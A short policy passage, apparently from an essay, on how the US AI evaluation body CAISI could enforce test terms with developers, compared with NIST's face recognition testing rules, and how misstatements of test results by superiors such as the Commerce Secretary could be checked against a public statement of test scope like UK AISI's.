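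CAISI may hesitate to enforce such terms because it depends on developers for access to their next models. NIST is stricter in its face recognition tests. Grother and colleagues warn that if NIST detects a developer's software trying to connect to an outside server, it stops all of that organisation's tests, deletes its reports and may disclose the violation. Developers accept this because buyers expect to see NIST's results. CAISI has less to offer developers, but applying the same rule to all of them would at least make a correction seem less targeted at one.

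Overstatement is harder to deal with when it comes from the body's own superiors. CAISI's staff can hardly correct the Commerce Secretary in public. But if CAISI had a standing public statement of what its tests do and don't establish, as UK AISI does, journalists and members of Congress could compare the Secretary's words with it.
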